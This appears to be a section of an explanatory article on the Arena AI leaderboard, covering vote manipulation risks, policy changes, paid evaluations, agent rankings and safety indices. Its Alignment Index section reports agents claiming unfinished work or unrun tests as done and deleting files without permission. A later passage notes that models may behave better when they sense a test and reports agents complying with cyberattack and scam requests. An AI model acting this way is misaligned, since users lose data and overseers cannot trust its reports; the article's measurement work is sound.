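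New prompts offer even less protection against dishonest votes. The paper didn't test for such votes, but it cites Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that hostile users could identify anonymous models from their answers and skew such a ranking at low cost. Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Arena already had defenses such as bot detection and limits on votes from one address. The studies predate its filter for unusual voting patterns, so they don't show how well the filter works.

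Small biases matter most when scores are close. If two models are truly 5 points apart, the 7-point winner's curse in the earlier example is enough to reverse their order. Arena's rank spread would show the two as tied, but a company claiming first place has little reason to mention the tie.

### How the rules have changed

Arena answered several of the criticisms by changing its policy. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, revised in 2025, stated for the first time that every developer may test multiple variants. This made the opportunity public without limiting it. The rules of 2026 can be compared with the five changes that *The Leaderboard Illusion* called urgent:

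| Recommended change | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena still gives these results only to the developer |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No stated cap beyond what Arena's system can handle |
| Retire open and closed models in equal proportion | No such rule |
| Give more battles to pairs whose result is uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, but Arena can adjust them |
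| List all retired models | Adopted in June 2025 |

Arena also planned a warning label that would mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In September 2025, it instead launched a "preliminary" label for any model that a developer tested anonymously and then released. This label covers far more models, but the policy now requires only "enough" fresh votes, without specifying a number.

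Arena's policy of April 2026 contains its clearest response to the Maverick episode. A developer may now get a score for a model that is available on Arena before its general release. The developer must first confirm in writing that the Arena version and the general release are identical, and Arena will remove the model if they differ. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, another version of the policy, keeps this rule and limits the leaderboard to developers' own foundation models.

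In its 2025 policy, Arena said that from July of that year it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce it. In the 2026 policy, Arena promises to share only "portions" of the data.

Arena could eliminate the winner's curse, and with it the benefit of a lucky test, by scoring every model only on votes cast after its release. It made a change of this kind for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, counting only votes from 1 July onward on four leaderboards, but did not give a reason in its changelog. Even if Arena applied the rule to every model, a developer that had tried 27 variants would still benefit from having found the one that voters liked best.

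## Paid evaluation and the founders' plans for testing AI

A developer that tests 27 variants wants to know which one won, but also what people liked, what annoyed them and on which tasks. Arena has sold that feedback since September 2025 through a service called AI Evaluations.

### The case against fixed tests

Static benchmarks cost developers far less to run than thousands of battles, but the founders say no collection of fixed tests covers what people do with a chatbot. In 2024 Angelopoulos told Latent Space that the best possible test of historical facts would show only which models are good at historical facts. Even with 50 such tests measuring 50 skills, he didn't see how to capture open-ended use.

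He conceded that Arena isn't "uniformly better than all other benchmarks" and that one would want evidence besides preference votes when testing coding or attempts to make a model misbehave.

The podcast's notes include an objection from Clémentine Fourrier of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She said nobody can reproduce an arena's results, because the same person might vote differently on another day or ask stronger models harder questions. Anonymous battles largely solve the second problem, since both models get the same prompt. The first problem matters most to a developer who wants to know whether yesterday's change to a model broke something, because new votes also reflect changes in the users and their questions, which a fixed test would rule out.

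When Arena announced its October 2026 funding, it added the argument that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model notices that it is being tested, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the round. This is a good reason to study ordinary use, where a request is less likely to look like a test.

### What AI Evaluations sells

LMArena launched its paid evaluation service for AI labs, other businesses and independent developers. Customers get a detailed evaluation based on users' feedback, a representative sample of that feedback to check the findings against, and a guaranteed delivery date. In January 2026 Angelopoulos compared the service to a "full body scan" for a model, according to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). The evaluation breaks down a model's performance in areas such as math, coding, following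 instructions and long conversations.

The launch post also promised that Arena would evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". This is the closest the company has come to writing down the founders' rule on payment. Arena's free evaluations start shortly before launch, when a developer is preparing a model for public release. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that labs pay for evaluation campaigns and that the price depends on the number of battles.

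A developer can buy battles and learn from them how to score better, even though it can't buy a score directly. In October 2026 Arena described training image models on five million of its users' votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. The training lifted FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight image model, to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. Five million votes is probably far more than most customers receive, and the explicit criteria account for some of the improvement. Still, the result supports the critics in the 2025 dispute over training on Arena's data, which lacked this kind of evidence.

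Arena's annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) grew from about $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Sacra attributes part of Arena's appeal to cheap labor. Arena's voters are unpaid, while Mercor, a company that supplies human experts, charges labs $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and others to grade answers.

Angelopoulos has acknowledged that this revenue depends on consumption and isn't recurring, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Customers pay for what they use, and they can use less the next month. Five weeks later, 20VC still described the $100 million as "ARR", which usually means annual recurring revenue, the income from subscriptions. Customers probably test most heavily before a launch, so multiplying a busy month's revenue by twelve could overstate the year's total. A lab that disliked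 a ranking could also cut its spending without waiting for a contract to end.

### The 2025 roadmap

The founders had discussed more ambitious uses of their data four months before AI Evaluations appeared. a16z's description of the May 2025 conversation between Midha and colleagues mentions a "CI/CD pipeline" for large models. CI/CD stands for continuous integration and continuous delivery, a software practice in which each change to a program triggers automatic tests and can go out to users the same day if it passes. The AI equivalent would be to evaluate each new version of a model while the developer is still building it.

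Human votes are a slow way to test models during development. A software test may take seconds, but a developer would need thousands of battles for every version to detect a ten-point improvement. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model an immediate rating, calibrated on real tasks, while human votes accumulate. This makes testing during development more practical, but it also means relying on automation for the kind of open-ended work that Chiang said in 2024 the team didn't know how to score automatically.

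The description also mentions an evaluation software development kit (SDK), code that developers could build into their own products, and personal leaderboards, which would rank models for one user. One chapter of the episode covers a leaderboard for each prompt, an idea that already existed as research.

### How Prompt-to-Leaderboard works

An overall ranking can hide large differences between tasks. Votes alone can't produce a separate ranking for every prompt, because most prompts would have only one vote. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick and colleagues (2025), a group that included all three founders, trained a language model to predict each prompt's ranking.

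The input is the text of a prompt. The output is a list of numbers, one for each AI model on the leaderboard, which estimate how strong each model is on that prompt. The chance that A beats B is then:

P(A beats B on this prompt) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Here s_A and s_B are the predicted strengths. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, except that the strengths now depend on the prompt. Training on prompts from past battles adjusts the system's predictions to make the actual votes more probable. The system can then estimate a ranking for a new prompt based on similar ones.

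Suppose the system gives A a strength of 1.2 and B a strength of 0.7 for a request to repair a database query. The difference is 0.5, so A should win about 62% of the time. For a request to write a poem, the strengths might be 0.4 and 0.9, so A should win only about 38% of the time. A leaderboard that averaged the two tasks would show a tie, which wouldn't help anyone choose between A and B for either task.

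The researchers used these predictions to build a router, a system that sends each prompt to the model most likely to do well. In January 2025 the router took first place on Arena's leaderboard, which is good evidence that models' strengths differ from prompt to prompt in predictable ways. But the router was trained on votes from Arena, which also uses votes to rank models, so the result doesn't show that its answers were more accurate or that people with different tastes would prefer them.

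Arena now offers a router called Max. The company says the version released in October 2026 performs about as well as the top models on Agent Arena and costs 37% less. Arena is therefore measuring its own product against its customers' models on its own leaderboard, a conflict that the founders' answers about payment don't cover. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop* describes the move as a step from keeping score to deciding which model handles real work.

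### From votes to measured behavior

Angelopoulos said in 2024 that it would be "fantastic" to run code inside a battle. In November 2025, LMArena launched Code Arena, where models build and debug whole web applications and users judge the working result. Seeing whether a page loads gives a voter much better evidence than reading the code.

Agent Mode went further by dropping the paired vote. An agent is a model that carries out a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A single session may last for hours, and asking a user to supervise two of them for the sake of a vote would be unreasonable. Arena instead gives each session one randomly chosen model and records what happens. Its original ranking combined five signals:

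- whether the user finally clicked "approve" or "disapprove"
- whether the user's praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the user accepted the agent's attempt to fix a mistake
- how many commands the agent needed to recover from an error
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

For each signal, Arena estimates what it calls net improvement:

net improvement of model A = average result with A − average result with a model picked at random

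If users approved 72% of the tasks done by model A and 65% of the tasks done by a randomly picked model, A's net improvement on that signal would be seven percentage points. Random assignment is essential because people choosing for themselves might save their hardest jobs for the strongest model, which would lower its success rate. Arena also reweights the sessions so that models it runs more often don't dominate the comparison, and it gives recent sessions more weight.

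The method quickly produces a lot of evidence. In one week around the launch, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%. The comparison between models is sound within its limits, but it can't determine which signals belong in the ranking or how to combine them. At launch Arena averaged the five signals, so how often a model invented tools counted as much as its users' final verdict. It updated the signals in November 2026.

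By then Arena offered separate rankings of agents for coding, general work, chat and other uses. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) drew on more than a million sessions with 69 models and ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first by 107 points. It also identified a model that performed nearly as well at a tenth of the price.

### Which plans became products

The founders have carried out many of their plans, especially those that produced another public ranking.

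| Plan, and when the founders discussed it | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Running code (2024) | Code Arena since November 2025, then Agent Mode |
| Red teaming, with rankings for the attackers (2024) | An early version in 2024; a safety ranking without human attackers in December 2026 |
| An evaluation SDK (May 2025) | Not among the products Arena announced from July to October 2026 |
| Personal leaderboards (May 2025) | Not among the public rankings in November 2026 |
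| Rankings by occupation and for expert prompts (late 2025) | Available since late 2025, including medicine, law and finance |
| Evaluating complete agents as well as models (late 2025) | A study of 21 combinations of model and coding software in September 2026 |
| Cost and speed beside quality (January 2026) | Cost per task added in August 2026 |

LMArena expanded into video more gradually, starting with a small experiment on the chat service Discord in the summer of 2025 and later moving it to the website. By November 2026 Arena had three video rankings, for making clips from text, making clips from images and editing clips.

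Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Angelopoulos thought it suited Arena because each attempt has a winner. The person wins by tricking the model into breaking its rules, and otherwise the model wins. The Bradley-Terry method could then rank the attackers, the models and the difficulty of each target together. This would have addressed one of the main doubts about Arena's voters by measuring each person's skill.

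Angelopoulos put off building an API, which would let other companies' software use Arena directly. He told Latent Space in late 2025 that there was "obviously a need" for one but that a startup should do one thing well. Sacra has since mentioned an API for Max, so he may have changed his mind. In January 2026 he ruled out building applications for single industries, because Arena would have to repeat the work for hundreds of uses. He preferred to give organizations analyses of how their staff use AI and which models suit them. Arena has kept to this, although since October 2026 Agent Mode has been able to connect to a user's Gmail, calendar and files, which makes it a general work assistant as well as a test.

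### The Alignment Index

Users' reactions are an incomplete measure of an agent's work. A user who asks for a program and sees it run may click "approve" without knowing that the agent skipped the tests it claimed to have run. Arena noticed this behavior in its early agent data and called it "bluffing", meaning that an agent presents incomplete work as complete when it could have admitted the problem.

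In October 2026 Arena published the Arena Alignment Index, which ranks models by whether they act as the user intended. It covers 27 models and 90,000 agent sessions with real users. IT之家 lists three kinds of failure:

- **Unauthorized action** is doing something the user didn't ask for, such as deleting files without permission.
- **False attribution** is crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source.
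- **Deceptive completion** is claiming to have finished a task, or part of one, that the agent didn't finish.

A judge can look for all three by comparing the user's request, the record of the agent's actions and the agent's final report. The case is easy if the agent reports that "all tests passed" but the record contains no test. Unauthorized action is harder to define. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder has probably allowed it to delete some files, but perhaps not the only copy of a contract.

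OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. Newer generations did better than older ones, but even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't.

Models ranked close together may not be in the right order. If 90,000 sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300. For a model that misbehaved in 2% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5% to 2.5%. That is precise enough to distinguish models with very different rates of misbehavior, but often not to distinguish sixth place from ninth.

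AI models almost certainly do most of the judging, since people would need about 15,000 hours to read all the sessions at ten minutes each. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. If people chose a model's answer in 40 battles out of 100, the same model acting as judge would choose it in about 68. The bias may be smaller here, because looking for a missing test is more factual than choosing the nicer answer. OpenAI's strong result would still be more convincing if judges from several companies agreed on it.

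### Rating customers on safety

20VC asked Angelopoulos in August 2026 whether the government, a neutral body or nobody should decide if a model is safe to release. Two months later, Arena said in its funding announcement that the world needed a neutral third party to check how safely AI behaves in real use, and that it was starting to fill that role.

A bad safety rating could hurt a lab more than a low place in a popularity ranking. A company may buy the third most popular model but refuse one known for deleting customers' files. Labs therefore have more reason to dispute a safety rating, and Arena can't reply that users decided it, because its own staff define which actions count as unauthorized. A small change to that definition, such as no longer counting the deletion of temporary files the agent created, could move several models up or down even if no one altered individual results.

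The early record is mildly reassuring because Arena published an index that ranked Anthropic's models sixth and ninth, even though they often lead rankings of ability. Arena could go further by letting outside researchers relabel a sample of the sessions. It already gives paying customers samples of the feedback behind their evaluations.

A second safety ranking followed on December 3, 2026. According to ifeng Tech's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations. The requests involved cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy, and a safe model should refuse all of them. Arena ran each request five times on 15 open-weight models, inside a sandbox cut off from the internet, and had other AI models judge whether the agent had helped.

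On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, made by the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, made by the Chinese company MiniMax. Over five attempts, M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If every attempt had carried the same independent 44.2% chance of compliance, the figure would have been about 95%. The model must therefore have refused some requests fairly consistently and complied with others repeatedly. This pattern is more useful to its developer than the average, because the developer can look for what the requests it repeatedly complied with have in common.

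Agents that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing a reply. Some agents refused only after taking a first step, and a test that checked only the final answer would have counted those runs as safe.

A model may notice that it is being tested in the sandbox and behave better than usual, a problem Arena had raised about fixed benchmarks. The ranking also leaves out closed models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, which is a more serious limitation for buyers. The makers of these models are among the labs that Arena works with most closely. Arena says it will test closed models next, using the same method. How it handles those results will be better evidence of its independence than the current ranking, which covers models from companies that may pay it little or nothing.
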